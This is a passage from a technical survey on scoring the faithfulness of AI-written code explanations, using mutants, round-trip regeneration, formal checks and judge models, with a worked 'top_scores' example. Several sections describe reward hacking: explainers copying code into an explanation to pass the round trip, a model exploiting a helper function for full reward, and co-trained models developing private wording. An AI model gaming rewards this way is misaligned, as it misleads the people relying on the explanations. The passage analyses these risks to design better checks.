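The fair comparison is with the second row, since claimcheck's judge gets the same list, and claimcheck scores 4.2 to 6.0 points higher. When the first model could see the requirement, the score fell by 0.8 to 3.0 points because the tool missed mismatches it had caught before, as one would expect if the restatement had begun to echo the requirement.

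But most of the gain came from accepting more matched pairs. On Lean, the share of mismatched pairs that the tool wrongly accepted rose from 4.1% to 11.6%. For a reward, those are the harmful errors, because a mistranslation the tool misses can let a false claim pass.

The gain from restatements also depends on the judge. DeepSeek V4 Pro, with reasoning switched off, scored 54.7 on Lean in a single call and 82.2 with restatements. Gemini 3.7 Flash, the strongest judge, scored between 92.2 and 95.6 in a single call with the list, and restatements changed this by less than a point. Amster and colleagues compared judges only on the version in which the judge also sees the formal text, which was the weaker version for Sonnet, so fully blind comparison might still help a strong judge. However, they also cite an earlier comparison from the Mathesis project, on model-written Lean statements, in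 which back-translation had an F1 score of 0.65 and a direct judge had 0.85.

Only the 362 Dafny pairs are about programs. The rest come from competition mathematics, and in Isabelle and Rocq most of the mismatches are simple negations, the easiest kind to notice. All 182 mismatched Dafny pairs still pass formal verification, so a successful proof does not show that the contract matches the sentence.

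### Verifying first and explaining afterwards

The order can also be reversed, with the English written last. *VIVERRA* (Wu, Klopfenstein and colleagues, 2026) has a language model write a C program from a task description and insert assertions into it. A bounded model checker then examines each assertion. Unlike a test, it considers every possible execution in which no loop runs more than a set number of times, here five. Viverra rewrites the assertions that pass into English comments marked as facts, and drops the rest.

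GPT-5.1 wrote 514 assertions for 17 tasks, from bubble sort to a Sudoku program. The model checker verified 474 of them outright and another five assuming that earlier assertions hold. Of the 35 it didn't verify, 14 came from one task, where the checker's approximations produced false counterexamples.

An explainer that works this way can't assert anything the checker has refuted, which is an advantage over checking free text afterward. But the proof applies only to a copy of the program in which a language model has shrunk the constants so that the loops fit the bound. A claim proved for sorting up to five numbers may be false for a hundred. The explanation also leaves out claims that are hard to verify. In the Sudoku program, the checker ran out of time on the assertion that rows, columns and boxes contain no repeats, which a reader would probably want to know.

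In a survey of online workers, readers with the comments were more accurate on eight of ten questions about the programs. On one question, accuracy rose from 40% to 100%. But Wu and colleagues based each question on a verified assertion, so a comment often contained the answer. The survey therefore shows that people use such comments, but not how much of the program they understood.

Viverra doesn't check the final step from assertion to English, and its own bubble-sort example shows why it needs to. The model first writes in words that the counter equals the total number of swaps. It then writes an assertion that `*total_swaps` equals `local_total_swaps`, directly after a line that copies one into the other. The assertion would hold even if the program never counted a swap, so a comment that described the counter as the total number of swaps would claim more than the model checker had verified.

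## Can altered copies of the program expose a plausible explanation?

Anyone can test Viverra's assertion about the swap counter by deleting the line that counts swaps and running the assertion again. If the assertion still passes, it carries no information about counting.

In mutation testing, a tool makes many copies of a program, each with one small deliberate change, and runs the project's tests on every copy. The tests "kill" a changed copy, called a mutant, if at least one of them detects the change. *Large Language Models for Multi-Lingual Equivalent Mutant Detection* (Shu, Tian and colleagues, 2026) defines the mutation score as the number of killed mutants divided by the number of non-equivalent mutants, meaning those whose behaviour changed.

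The mutation score normally measures the quality of tests, but mutants can also be used to evaluate explanations. One way is to change the code, ask for a new explanation and see whether it differs from the original. Another is to keep the original explanation and check whether it is true of the program and false of the mutants.

### Three mutants of `top_scores`

Three single edits to `top_scores` give three mutants: `>=` becomes `>`, `reverse=True` disappears so that the sort runs from lowest to highest, or `[]` becomes `ys`. With `xs` = [5, 9, 2], they return:

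| k | Original | `>=` becomes `>` | `reverse=True` removed | `[]` becomes `ys` |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | [] | [] | [] | [] |
| 1 | [9] | [9] | [2] | [9] |
| 2 | [9, 5] | [9, 5] | [2, 5] | [9, 5] |
| 3 | [] | [9, 5, 2] | [] | [9, 5, 2] |
| 4 | [] | [] | [] | [9, 5, 2] |

E2 is false of all three mutants. Its claim that the function sorts highest first rules out the mutant without `reverse=True`, and its claim about the empty list rules out the `>` and `ys` mutants. E4 covers only values of `k` below the number of scores. For those values, the `>` and `ys` mutants behave exactly like the original, so E4 rules out only the mutant without `reverse=True`.

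E1 is false of the original program but accurately explains the `ys` mutant, which is one edit away. The altered copy of E2, with "at most" in place of "less than", scored very well on word overlap. It is also false of the original, but it accurately describes the `>` mutant.

### Scoring a fixed explanation

Let $P$ be the program and $M$ a set of its non-equivalent mutants. The mutant-exclusion score of an explanation $E$ is

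$$X(E) = \begin{cases} \dfrac{|\{m \in M : E \text{ is false of } m\}|}{|M|} & \text{if } E \text{ is true of } P \\[2ex] 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

| Explanation | True of the original? | Mutants ruled out | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| E1 | No | 2 of 3 | 0 |
| E2 | Yes | 3 of 3 | 1 |
| E3 | Yes, if read charitably | 0 of 3 | 0 |
| E4 | Yes | 1 of 3 | 0.33 |

Without the condition that $E$ is true of $P$, E1 would score 0.67, twice as much as E4.

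E3 scores zero only if "top" is read loosely enough to include the lowest score, as in golf. E3 then fits all three mutants. If "top" must mean "highest", E3 rules out the unreversed mutant and ties with E4. To avoid rewarding vagueness, a checker can count a mutant as ruled out only if the explanation is false of it on every reasonable reading.

If these four explanations formed a training group, only E2 would get a positive advantage. E4's score would equal the group's mean, and E1 and E3 would score below it.

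The checker still needs a way to decide whether a sentence is true of a program. It can translate the sentences into tests once and run those tests on every copy, which takes little compute. But if the translator silently corrected E1, E1 would get a high score.

Researchers have scored formal conditions this way since at least 2023. In *Can Large Language Models Transform Natural Language Intent into Formal Method Postconditions?*, Endres, Fakhoury and colleagues (2023) had models write postconditions for 164 Python problems, then measured how many faulty programs each correct postcondition rejected. A set of postconditions rejects a faulty program if the program violates at least one of them. The atomic claims of an explanation combine in the same way.

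Simpler postconditions were true more often but rejected fewer faulty programs. When Endres and colleagues gave GPT-4 a problem description and asked for a postcondition, 63% of its answers held on the reference program, and those that held rejected 85% of the faulty programs on average. When they asked for a simpler postcondition covering one aspect of the behaviour, 77% held, but those rejected only 52%.

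What a postcondition checked made a larger difference. Postconditions that only checked the type of the result rejected 27% of the faulty programs on average, while those that checked whether part of the result equaled another expression rejected 89%. Type checks were also the most common kind. In prose, a type check would be "returns a list", which is true of `top_scores` and all three mutants.

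*POSTCONDBENCH* repeats the exercise on 420 methods from real projects and requires a correct set of postconditions to reject every mutant. GPT-5's first answer was correct 48% of the time and rejected every mutant 26% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was correct more often (63%) but rejected every mutant less often (21%), so a reward for correctness alone would have favoured the less informative model. In 39 of 50 correct but incomplete cases, the postconditions constrained the return value too weakly, for example by covering only special cases.

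Prose explanations may be correct more often than contracts, because 54% of a sample of incorrect answers came from misuse of the contract language. But translating the prose into contracts would involve the same difficulty.

The benchmark's results did not depend much on which mutants it used. Randomly dropping five of the eleven types of mechanical edit, or half of the mutants a language model wrote, changed the average share of complete answers by less than 4%.

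### Do fresh explanations follow the code?

Khatib, Vasilescu and colleagues (2026), in *Using Mutation-Analysis to Examine an LLM's Ability to Summarize Code*, tested the other approach, in which the model writes a new explanation for each mutant. They made three kinds of change by hand. Statement mutations removed, duplicated or moved a line. Value mutations changed a constant or a parameter, and decision mutations changed an arithmetic or logical operator.

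The model explained the original and the mutant in separate sessions, each with a plain request to explain the code in English. A person then compared the two summaries, and the result was positive if that person could identify the change from them.

The first experiment used GPT-4 and 324 mutants of 12 synthetic Python programs, three at each of four levels of complexity:

| Type of program | Change visible in the summaries |
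|---|---|
| Single function | 76.5% |
| Single class | 33.3% |
| Several classes | 28.4% |
| Several classes with multithreading | 17.3% |

Two of the researchers independently graded all 324 pairs and agreed on 96.6% of them. Neither the kind of mutation nor its position in the file had a statistically significant effect. The effect of length is harder to separate from that of complexity. The median program was 60 lines long in the positive cases and 116 in the negative ones. With only three programs per level, one unusual program could also shift a rate considerably. GPT-4 wrote most of the code, which may have made the code easier for it to summarize.

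Khatib and colleagues found that summaries failed in two ways, one of which was giving too little detail. For example, one mutant of a function that finds the root of a set no longer returned the root, but both summaries omitted the return value, so they did not show the change.

Other summaries described the expected algorithm instead of the code. When the researchers deleted the line that advances an index in a merge sort, GPT-4 still described the index as advancing. When they changed a function to return the last element of a heap instead of the first, GPT-4 still wrote that it returns the smallest. In a shop program, they made a function print each customer's cart instead of the wallet balance but kept the label "Wallet: ", and GPT-4 described it as printing balances. A reader who knows the standard algorithm would find these false summaries plausible. The published rates combine both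 kinds of failure, so not all of the 23.5% of single-function cases that failed involved false summaries.

A positive result doesn't show that the explanations are true either. Suppose a model explains `top_scores` with E1 and explains the unreversed mutant as "Returns the k lowest scores, lowest first, or all of them if there are fewer than k." A grader would spot the missing `reverse=True` and mark the pair positive, although both explanations are false for `k` = 3.

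One of the study's positive cases, in which the researchers changed a merge sort to split its list at a third of its length instead of half, has a related weakness. GPT-4 pointed out the change as a mistake. If the rest of the function is the usual recursive code, the altered version fails on any list of two or more items, because it keeps calling itself on the same two-item list. The grading rule requires the summaries to reveal the edit, but not the resulting failure.

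The second experiment used programs that people had written. Khatib and colleagues drew 50 at random from a collection of Python problems designed to be absent from training data, and made one mutant of each kind. They then repeated the test with GPT-5.2 on the same 150 mutants:

| Kind of mutation | GPT-4 | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Statement | 46.0% | 76.0% |
| Decision | 44.0% | 88.0% |
| Value | 58.0% | 92.0% |
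| All | 49.3% | 85.3% |

GPT-4's rate on these 50 programs was 27 points lower than the 76.5% it had reached on synthetic single functions, which are comparable because most of the 50 were also single functions. The problems were harder, and GPT-4 had not written the code. Khatib and colleagues note that GPT-4 still did better than its 38.9% average on the synthetic programs, and attribute this to the simpler structure of the 50.

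The gain from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2 is large, but it was measured on short programs. The study did not test GPT-5.2 on the programs with classes and threads, where GPT-4 had done badly. One researcher graded both models in this part of the study. Khatib and colleagues argue that any bias would affect the two equally, which is reasonable if their summaries were otherwise similar. If GPT-5.2 wrote longer summaries, the grader had more places to notice a difference.

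When GPT-5.2 reflected the change, it also used words such as "bug" or "incorrect" in more than 48% of cases. Khatib and colleagues suggest that it may have succeeded by recognising departures from a standard algorithm. That would help less with code that has no standard version.

The paper also misdates the release of GPT-5.2 to January 2025 and describes the gain as 14 months of progress. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.2* (2025) is dated December 11, 2025, about 25 months after the GPT-4 version in the comparison.

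A drawback of using this approach as a reward is that it measures how well a model responds to code changes across pairs of summaries, whereas training needs a score for one explanation of one program. The exclusion score provides that directly.

### Mutants as a test of the judge

Li and Shin (2024), in *Mutation-based Consistency Testing for Evaluating the Code Understanding Capability of LLMs*, keep a description fixed, change the program, and test whether a model can detect that the two no longer match. They first show the model the description with a correct program. If the model accepts the pair, they mutate the program and show the model each mutant with the original description. The score is the percentage of mutants for which the model detects the mismatch.

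The study used 2,400 mutants in six programming languages. GPT-3.5 detected about a third of the mismatches and GPT-4 about 85%. GPT-4's rate was lowest, at 81.5%, for changed comparison operators, such as `>=` changed to `>`. Both models are now old, so these rates are weak evidence of how well current judges would do.

Adding one worked example to the prompt raised GPT-3.5's average from 33% to 85%. Li and Shin credit the example with improving the model's understanding. But the correct answer was "inconsistent" both in the example and for every mutant in the test, so the example may instead have made the model more likely to give that answer. Requiring the model to accept the original program guards against this only if the prompt for that program also includes the example.

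A judge that finds fault with any altered code, as GPT-4-turbo may have done in Crupi and colleagues' experiment, would inflate the exclusion score, so any judge also needs to be tested on changes that don't affect what the program does.

### Mutants that change nothing

Replacing `len(ys)` with `len(xs)` in `top_scores` produces an equivalent mutant, because sorting a list doesn't change its length. A fresh explanation of the mutant should match the original explanation, but a careless experimenter would count the match as a failure. No true explanation of the function's behaviour can rule out the mutant, so including it would cut E2's exclusion score from 1 to 0.75.

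Shu and colleagues cite estimates that between 4% and 39% of mutants in real software are equivalent. At the upper end, a perfect explanation would score only 0.61. Identifying equivalent mutants is also undecidable, so no algorithm can do it correctly in every case. Language models can help, although in Shu and colleagues' comparison of 13 models, small code models fine-tuned for the task did better than models that were only prompted.

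Equivalent mutants do less harm in group-relative training than you might expect from these numbers. Every explanation in a group is tested on the same mutants, so the equivalent ones shrink all the scores by the same factor, which cancels out in the advantage formula. They matter more when a developer sets a fixed pass mark or adds the score to another reward. *SWE-Proof* (2026), which tests formal specifications by mutating the code and keeping the specification fixed, requires a specification to reject only 80% of mutants.

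A mutant can survive a check because it is equivalent to the original program or because the check is too weak. *MutDafny* (2025) examined 284 mutants that formal specifications had failed to reject. Of these, 157 were equivalent, 77 pointed to weak specifications, and 50 remained unclear. *Beyond Rule-Based Mutation Testing* (2026) studied mutants written by language models and found that only 9 of 65 undetected mutants were equivalent, while 49 contained serious edge-case bugs that an extended set of tests had missed.

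That second result shows a risk in the usual remedy, which is to keep only mutants that at least one test distinguishes from the original. Endres and colleagues and *POSTCONDBENCH* both do this. The filter removes every equivalent mutant, but it also removes mutants that behave differently only in cases the tests don't cover. For example, the `>` mutant of `top_scores` differs from the original only when `k` equals the number of scores. Without a test at that boundary, the filter would discard the mutant that best checks whether an explanation gets the boundary right.

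*Spec-Harness* avoids the problem by altering outputs instead of programs. For each recorded input, it changes the correct output into up to five wrong ones and checks whether the specification rejects them. For `k` = 3, it might replace [] with [9], which E2 rules out and E4 permits. If a program can return only one output for each input, every altered output must be wrong. But an arbitrary wrong output may not match any mistake a reader would make.

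### Mutants unlike real mistakes

Mutation testing assumes that tests good enough to catch simple faults will probably catch complex ones too. *Does mutation testing improve testing practices?* (2021) calls this the coupling effect. The evidence is favourable but mixed. *Are mutants a valid substitute for real faults in software testing?* (René Just and colleagues, 2014) studied 357 real faults and found that test suites that detected more mutants also tended to detect more real faults, regardless of what share of the code they ran. *How Closely are Common Mutation Operators Coupled to Real Faults?* (2023) compared 32,002 mutants with 144 real faults. Only about 10% of the mutants were strongly coupled to a real fault, and about half of the faults had at least one strongly coupled mutant.

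Language models can produce more realistic mutants. In *Boosting LLMs for Mutation Generation*, Wang, Deng and colleagues (2026) gave models examples of similar real bugs and fine-tuned them on mutants that behaved like real bugs. They measured how well the tests that expose a real bug also detect the mutants. The detection rate for their mutants was 92.6%, compared with 57.9% and 32.0% for two earlier methods. One of their mutants counts a dataset's columns instead of its rows, a mistake that a hurried reader might well make too.

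They also measure how similar a mutant $m$ is to a real bug $b$ with the Ochiai coefficient:

$$\text{Ochiai}(m, b) = \frac{|F_m \cap F_b|}{\sqrt{|F_m| \times |F_b|}}$$

where $F_m$ and $F_b$ are the sets of tests that fail on each. The average was only 0.38 even with the new method, so most mutants still failed a rather different set of tests from the bug.

Mutants used to check explanations should resemble misreadings more than bugs. The `ys` mutant of `top_scores` is the most useful one because it does what most readers would expect the original to do. The same coefficient can measure how close another mutant comes to that expectation. If the five values of `k` are the tests, the `ys` mutant fails for 3 and 4 and the `>` mutant fails for 3, so their similarity is 1/√2 ≈ 0.71. The unreversed mutant fails for 1 and 2, so its similarity to the `ys` mutant is 0. An explainer that always describes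 the sort order correctly could still write E1.

Endres and colleagues' method of making mutants could supply such misreadings. They had GPT-3.5 write many solutions from a problem's description and kept the distinct ones that failed the tests. They also asked it for deliberately faulty solutions to enlarge the set. Correct postconditions that GPT-3.5 wrote from the descriptions rejected 72% of the whole set on average, but only 62% of the solutions it had got wrong without being asked to.

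To adapt this to explanations, a developer could give a model only the name `top_scores` and the parameter list, have it write functions from them, and keep those that differ from the real function. Many of these functions would probably return all the scores when `k` is 3, so they would test for E1 directly.

### Changes that a good explanation may ignore

Not every change deserves a mention. Consider a fourth mutant of `top_scores` that returns the same outputs but sorts the caller's list in place. E2 doesn't rule it out, so its exclusion score falls to 0.75. Someone who only needs the result would hardly miss a sentence about the caller's list, while someone who reuses that list afterwards might need it badly. (How much detail an explanation owes its reader is a separate question.)

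*TestSuiteBench* (2026), a benchmark for tests that coding agents write from specifications, sorts surviving mutants by whether the specification omits the behaviour or leaves it ambiguous, misleads the reader about it, or makes it clear. In the last case, the fault lies with the tests. They are also at fault if the specification doesn't state the behaviour explicitly but its most natural interpretation would have prevented the error.

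Judging explanations by their natural interpretation is riskier, because natural interpretation also produces plausible errors. E4 does not specify what happens when `k` is 3, and most readers would assume that the program behaves like the `ys` mutant. A checker that excused the omission because readers would naturally fill it in would be accepting the misunderstanding that the mutant was meant to expose.

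A developer can settle part of the question in advance by deciding what counts as behaviour. If only outputs count, the mutant that sorts in place is equivalent to the original program and is excluded from the score. If side effects also count, the mutant is included. An explanation that doesn't mention the caller's list then loses a quarter of its score, and one that makes a false claim about the list loses all of it.

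## Can the program be rebuilt from its explanation?

A round-trip check has a model rebuild the program from the explanation alone, then compares the two versions. If the explanation misstates or omits something, the rebuilt program should behave differently from the original. CASCADE also has a model write a second program from a description, but uses it only to find out whether a failed test is itself at fault, whereas in a round trip the second program determines the score.

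### Round-trip correctness

Allamanis, Panthaplackel and Yin (2024), in *Unsupervised Evaluation of Code LLMs with Round-Trip Correctness*, use the idea to compare language models. They take a few lines of code from a tested project and proceed as follows:

1. A model describes the lines in at most 128 characters. It does this three times, with enough randomness for the descriptions to vary.
2. A TODO comment containing the description takes the place of the lines. The code around them stays.
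3. The same model, which no longer sees the original lines, writes code for the TODO.
4. The project's unit tests run on the result, which scores 1 if they all pass and 0 otherwise.
5. The average over all attempts is the model's round-trip correctness on those lines.

If the model writes $N_f$ explanations of program $P$, and $N_b$ programs $Q_{ij}$ from the $i$-th explanation, then

$$\text{RTC}(P) \approx \frac{1}{N_f N_b}\sum_{i=1}^{N_f}\sum_{j=1}^{N_b} \text{sim}(Q_{ij}, P)$$

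where sim is the 1 or 0 from the tests. To reward a single explanation, a trainer would average only over the programs rebuilt from that explanation.

A model can sometimes predict the missing lines from the surrounding code. Allamanis and colleagues therefore repeat the last three steps with the comment "TODO: Implement." in place of the explanation and subtract the result. They call the difference the forward lift. A positive lift means the explanations helped, and a negative one suggests they confused the model. A lift near zero means the explanations were uninformative or the code was easy to predict.

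### Rebuilding `top_scores`

Given E1 and the function's name and parameters, a competent model would probably write this:

```python
def top_scores(xs, k):
    return sorted(xs, reverse=True)[:k]
```

For `xs` = [5, 9, 2], the new function matches the original for `k` = 1 and `k` = 2. It differs at `k` = 3, where it returns [9, 5, 2] and the original returns an empty list. The table shows what would probably happen with each explanation:

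| Given to the regenerator, besides the name | True of the original? | Matches for k = 1 and 2 | Matches for k = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | Yes | No |
| E1 | No | Yes | No |
| E2 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| E3 | Yes, if read charitably | Yes | No |
| E4 | Yes | Yes | No |

If the tests cover only `k` = 1 and `k` = 2, every row gets full marks and the lift is zero. With a test at `k` = 3, only E2 passes. E4 is true but fails, as E1 does, because the regenerator fills the gap in E4 with the usual behaviour. A failed round trip therefore doesn't show whether the explanation misstated something or left it out.

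This check depends on good tests as much as any other does. Allamanis and colleagues discarded about 40% of their sampled code passages because deleting them changed no test result, even though the tests ran those lines. Any explanation of such a passage would have passed, as long as the code rebuilt from it didn't break the rest of the program.

A checker can run both programs on any input and compare the results, so it doesn't have to rely on a project's tests. *QiMeng-CodeV-R1* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) does this for Verilog, a language for describing circuits, with many thousands of random inputs per circuit. The comparison wrongly rejected only 0.3% of correct circuits, but it caught just 65% of the subtle errors that a model planted in circuits with internal memory. Random inputs can easily miss a boundary like the one in `top_scores`.

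### What the scores show

Allamanis and colleagues tested seven models on HumanEval. The table gives five of them, with the score for no description worked out by subtracting the lift:

| Model | Solved from the original task description | Rebuilt with no description | Rebuilt from the model's own description (round-trip correctness) | Forward lift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2-S | 19.5% | 8.5% | 8.3% | −0.2 |
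| Gemini Nano 2 | 33.4% | 15.2% | 18.9% | 3.7 |
| StarCoder2 15B | 46.3% | 11.0% | 31.7% | 20.7 |
| Gemini 1 Pro | 63.4% | 15.2% | 34.8% | 19.6 |
| DeepSeekCoder 33B | 75.6% | 9.8% | 40.2% | 30.4 |

Round-trip scores correlate with scores on the original task at 0.96, and Allamanis and colleagues conclude that the round trip is a valid measure of a model's coding ability. But the correlation is weak evidence that the model's explanations are true. Gemini Nano 2 scored 15.2% with no description, so about four-fifths of its round-trip score did not depend on its explanations. On passages from 58 open-source projects, where the code was harder to infer from names and context, explanations raised Nano 2's score by an average of 7.0 points and Gemini Pro's by 21.5.

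In one example, Gemini Pro wrote three descriptions of a few lines of code that update a count when a fixed-size window of recent items is full. One description left out the condition that the window must be full, and another was wrong. Both failed the round trip. The third said to "discard the oldest element", although the original code only reads it. The rebuilt code discarded it and still passed, because the window drops its oldest item anyway when a new one arrives. The round trip checked only the outcome, so it did not detect the difference.

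HumanEvalExplain, a 2023 benchmark, has the same form. A model explains a HumanEval function and then has to write it again from the explanation. Allamanis and colleagues describe it as a special case of their method that omits repeated sampling. The functions are short and their names often reveal the answer, so the benchmark is a poor guide to what current models can do with real files.

*Compact Documentation for Coding Agents* (Arman and Molybog, 2026) gives a better idea of the scores on longer code. Arman and Molybog took eleven files of 48 to 2,470 lines from SymPy, a mathematics library, and had Gemini 3.5 Flash describe each one and rebuild it from its description. The rebuilt files passed 32% of the original tests on average. Four files passed no tests in any of the three runs. Only the shortest file passed every test in all three, and its description was 1.57 times as long as its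 code.

Across the eleven files, those with longer descriptions relative to their code tended to score better (a correlation of 0.88). Arman and Molybog take this as a sign that heavy compression loses necessary details. It probably does, but the files with relatively long descriptions were also mostly the shorter files, which are easier to rebuild.

Maveli, Vergari and Cohen (2026), in *Can LLMs Compress (and Decompress)?*, use "round trip" in a different sense. Their benchmark gives a model the code of a compression algorithm and asks it to work out the compressed form of some data, or to recover the data from that form. The data has to come back exactly, whereas a rebuilt program only has to behave like the original. Models often pass each step separately but fail when the steps are combined, which shows that their grasp of the code is inconsistent. No step involves an explanation, so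 the results don't measure faithfulness.

### Has anyone trained an explainer this way?

No published training run appears to have rewarded a code explainer for how well a model could rebuild the program from its explanation. Masud and colleagues recommend text similarity for judging descriptions of code, but recommend running tests when a model translates code from one programming language to another. Tests would also work for descriptions if a model turned the description back into code, because the English would then be only an intermediate step between two programs that can both run.

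Arman and Molybog come closest. They left the explainer's weights alone and improved its instructions. A second model repeatedly rewrote the prompt, and a new version $\pi$ replaced the old one if it raised

$$J(\pi) = \text{average share of tests passed} - 0.1 \times \frac{\text{average description length in words}}{300}$$

Adding 300 words therefore improves the score only if it raises the pass rate by more than ten percentage points. On three training files, the loop first reached a perfect pass rate and then shortened the descriptions. On two files it had never used, the pass rate rose from 0.5 to 1.0. Two files are too few to show that the gain is general, as Arman and Molybog acknowledge.

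The final prompt asked for every import, the exact value of every constant, and the condition for every exception and return path. An explainer needs that last instruction to get `top_scores` right. But a description that follows all these instructions is close to the code written out in English.

A description is useful mainly to someone who can't see the code. When coding agents had to fix bugs in the eleven files without access to the source, their average pass rate rose from 0.08 with no description to 0.71 with the optimized descriptions. In the largest test with the source available, agents solved 29 of 58 tasks with short descriptions of the relevant file and 33 without them, which was not a significant difference.

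Another of their experiments shows why an agent's success would be a bad substitute for the round trip. An access-control program applied its rules in the order they arrived, although its designers intended rules to apply by priority. The agent had to add a method that used priority. It failed all four attempts when given an outside documentation tool's correct description of what the program did, and succeeded in all four when given a description of the intended rule. The faithful description would score zero if judged by the agent's success, because the task required knowing what the designers intended.

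Zhu and colleagues combine a round trip with reinforcement learning, but they do it to train a model that writes code. One model described about 150,000 pieces of Verilog, and a second tried to rebuild the code from the descriptions. They kept a description as a training problem only if the rebuilt circuit matched the original, and about 3,100 remained after further filtering. They then rewarded a third model for solving those problems, but did not train the model that wrote the descriptions.

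Vijayaraghavan, Mackin and colleagues (2026), in *ROSUM-MCTS*, do select explanations with a reward, again for hardware code. Their system splits a circuit description into a tree of parts and summarizes the smallest parts first. At each higher level it writes several candidate summaries with four different prompts and keeps the one with the highest value of

$$R = \alpha R_F + \beta R_{LCA} + \gamma R_{FC}$$

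where $R_F$ measures fluency, $R_{LCA}$ measures similarity to the summaries of the smaller parts, and $R_{FC}$ is called functional correctness. The name of the last term is misleading. To compute it, a language model reads the code and the summary and returns a number between 0 and 1, so it is a model judge. The system neither rebuilds nor runs anything, and the search changes no model's weights.

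Removing the judge's term lowered the share of Verilog summaries that another model preferred from 64.2% to 60.4% for GPT-4o and from 55.6% to 49.7% for Llama 3. We can't tell from this whether the term made the summaries more accurate, because the evaluation never tested them against the circuit's behaviour.

### From a matching program to a true explanation

Zhu and colleagues support their filter with a theorem that if the rebuilt program is certain to be equivalent to the original, the explanation is certain to be correct. The theorem makes the strong assumption that if a model would explain a program the same way every time, that explanation is right. A model that always explains `top_scores` with E1 violates this assumption, so the theorem doesn't cover the confident, plausible mistakes that a reward has to catch.

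*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* takes the opposite view in a neighbouring field. It examines a method that describes a language model's internal state in words and then rebuilds the state from those words. According to the paper, rebuilding the state successfully shows only that the words contain enough information to identify it, and a false sentence can contain that information too.

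The objection is weaker for code. The round trip compares behaviour, so a false claim about behaviour will normally spoil the rebuilt program if the regenerator follows it. But a claim that the regenerator doesn't need, such as why `top_scores` returns an empty list, can be false without affecting the result. The regenerator may also ignore the explanation entirely.

### Repair

A regenerator is trained on a great deal of ordinary code and tends to write more of it. *Assessing the Latent Automated Program Repair Capabilities of Large Language Models* (Vallecillos Ruiz, Grishina and colleagues, 2024) uses this tendency to fix bugs. The researchers had GPT-4 translate faulty Java functions into English and back, without asking it to repair anything. The result passed all the tests for 100 of 164 bugs, and the researchers checked those fixes by hand and judged 97 correct. They attribute this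 to "regression toward the mean", since common code patterns are mostly free of bugs.

GPT-4 could remove a bug either when it describes the function or when it regenerates the code from that description. It might describe the function as it should have been, which is the mistake in E1. Or it might describe the bug accurately but write the correct function anyway, and a reward would then penalize a faithful explanation for a change made during regeneration.

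It is worse for a reward when the regenerator corrects a false explanation. Suppose the original is the ordinary one-line function that returns the `k` highest scores, and the explanation is "Sorts the scores in ascending order and returns the first k." This is false because it describes returning the lowest scores. But a regenerator given the function's name, `top_scores`, may treat "ascending" as a mistake and sort in descending order. The rebuilt program then matches the original, and the false explanation receives the full reward.

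*When Prompt Under-Specification Improves Code Correctness* (2026) suggests that generated code can depend only loosely on the exact wording of a request. It altered the descriptions of programming problems. On HumanEval, one kind of alteration broke about 2.5 solutions for every one it fixed. On LiveCodeBench, a set of contest problems, alterations fixed about as many solutions as they broke, so they did not lower the overall success rate.

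The forward lift can help a trainer choose programs, but it doesn't help rank explanations of the same program. It subtracts the same number from each explanation's score, and that number cancels out in the group-relative advantage. If a regenerator can already write a program from its name, the trainer should drop that program or give the function a neutral name. Unusual programs, including mutants, are better material because a regenerator relying on habit would tend to write something else.

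A developer can also measure repair directly by planting an error in a true explanation and rebuilding the program from it. If the rebuilt program still matches the original, the regenerator isn't relying on that part of the explanation, so a match is no evidence that the part is correct.

### Copying

The easiest way to make a program rebuildable from its explanation is to include the program in the explanation. Allamanis and colleagues think ordinary models are unlikely to do this, but warn that it can "arise naturally" if someone trains a model on their measure.

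A copy of the program contains no misstatement, but it is useless to a reader who wanted English, and it can let false statements around it pass the check. For example, an explanation could consist of E1 followed by the body of `top_scores`. The regenerator would probably use the code and ignore E1, so the false sentence would pass.

*Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) describes a similar shortcut in a training run. A model had to write a program that satisfied a formal specification, and one specification contained a helper function that already computed the answer. The model could earn the full reward by calling the helper.

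A length limit is not enough to prevent an explanation from copying the code. The two lines in the body of `top_scores` are 67 characters long without indentation, while E2 is 108. A copy would therefore fit within the 128 characters that Allamanis and colleagues allow, and a penalty on length would favour it over a true sentence in English. Arman and Molybog's ratio of description length to code length has the same weakness for short, dense functions.

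A checker should look for copying directly, for example by rejecting explanations that contain code or share long sequences of symbols with the source. *Generalized CycleGRPO for Fine-Grained Multimodal Understanding and Grounding* (2026) includes such a check in a related training method for images. A model describes a region of an image, a second step locates the region from the description, and the reward combines the accuracy of that step with checks for leaked information and repetition. A line-by-line paraphrase of code would still pass such a filter. A trainer could discourage such paraphrasing by specifying how detailed the explanation should be, but someone would then have to judge whether the explainer complied.

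### Private wording

If the explainer and the regenerator train together, they can learn meanings that nobody else shares. The regenerator might learn that "or all of them if there are fewer than k" means returning an empty list when `k` reaches the number of scores. It would then rebuild `top_scores` perfectly from E1, even though E1 would still mislead human readers.

The method for describing a model's internal states faces this risk because it trains both halves together. Its developers acknowledge that the training objective doesn't require human-readable text, and that in the limit the explainer could quote its input or write text that only its partner can decode. They report that neither has happened so far. They first train both models on ordinary English summaries, then add a Kullback–Leibler penalty that grows as the explainer's word choices drift from those it made after the first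 stage.

These measures keep the text readable but don't make it accurate. The rate of invented details stayed about the same during training, even though removing a true claim hurt the reconstruction more than removing a false one.

For code, a trainer can freeze the regenerator. The explainer could still find phrases that one model interprets oddly, so it is safer to use several regenerators from different developers and keep one out of training as a check. A separate model could also paraphrase each explanation before the regenerators use it. This would probably remove any private code, but a careless paraphrase could also lose a correctly stated boundary.

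Allamanis and colleagues deliberately used the same model to explain the code and to rebuild it. They wanted to compare models, and poor explanations from a different model would have lowered the score of a model that writes code well. A reward for faithful explanations has a different aim, and it is a drawback there if the model that explains the code and the model that rebuilds it share the same habits.

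### When a true explanation fails

E2 can also score zero because the regenerator makes a mistake. Two open models that Arman and Molybog tried as regenerators scored zero on every file because they imported things that don't exist. Even with Gemini 3.5 Flash, most of the complete failures came from syntax errors, faulty imports and similar defects that stopped the tests from starting. These failures undercut Arman and Molybog's claim that a test fails "exactly when" the description omits the behaviour it checks.

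The scores also vary from run to run, even with the randomness setting at zero. One 205-line file averaged 0.61 over three runs, with a standard deviation of 0.54, which implies roughly one complete failure and two near-complete successes.

Khatib and colleagues rejected regeneration, arguing that noise from rewriting the code could hide whether a summary had captured a change as small as a single operator or value. The concern is greatest for long programs, where a boundary may be one of dozens of details the regenerator has to get right.

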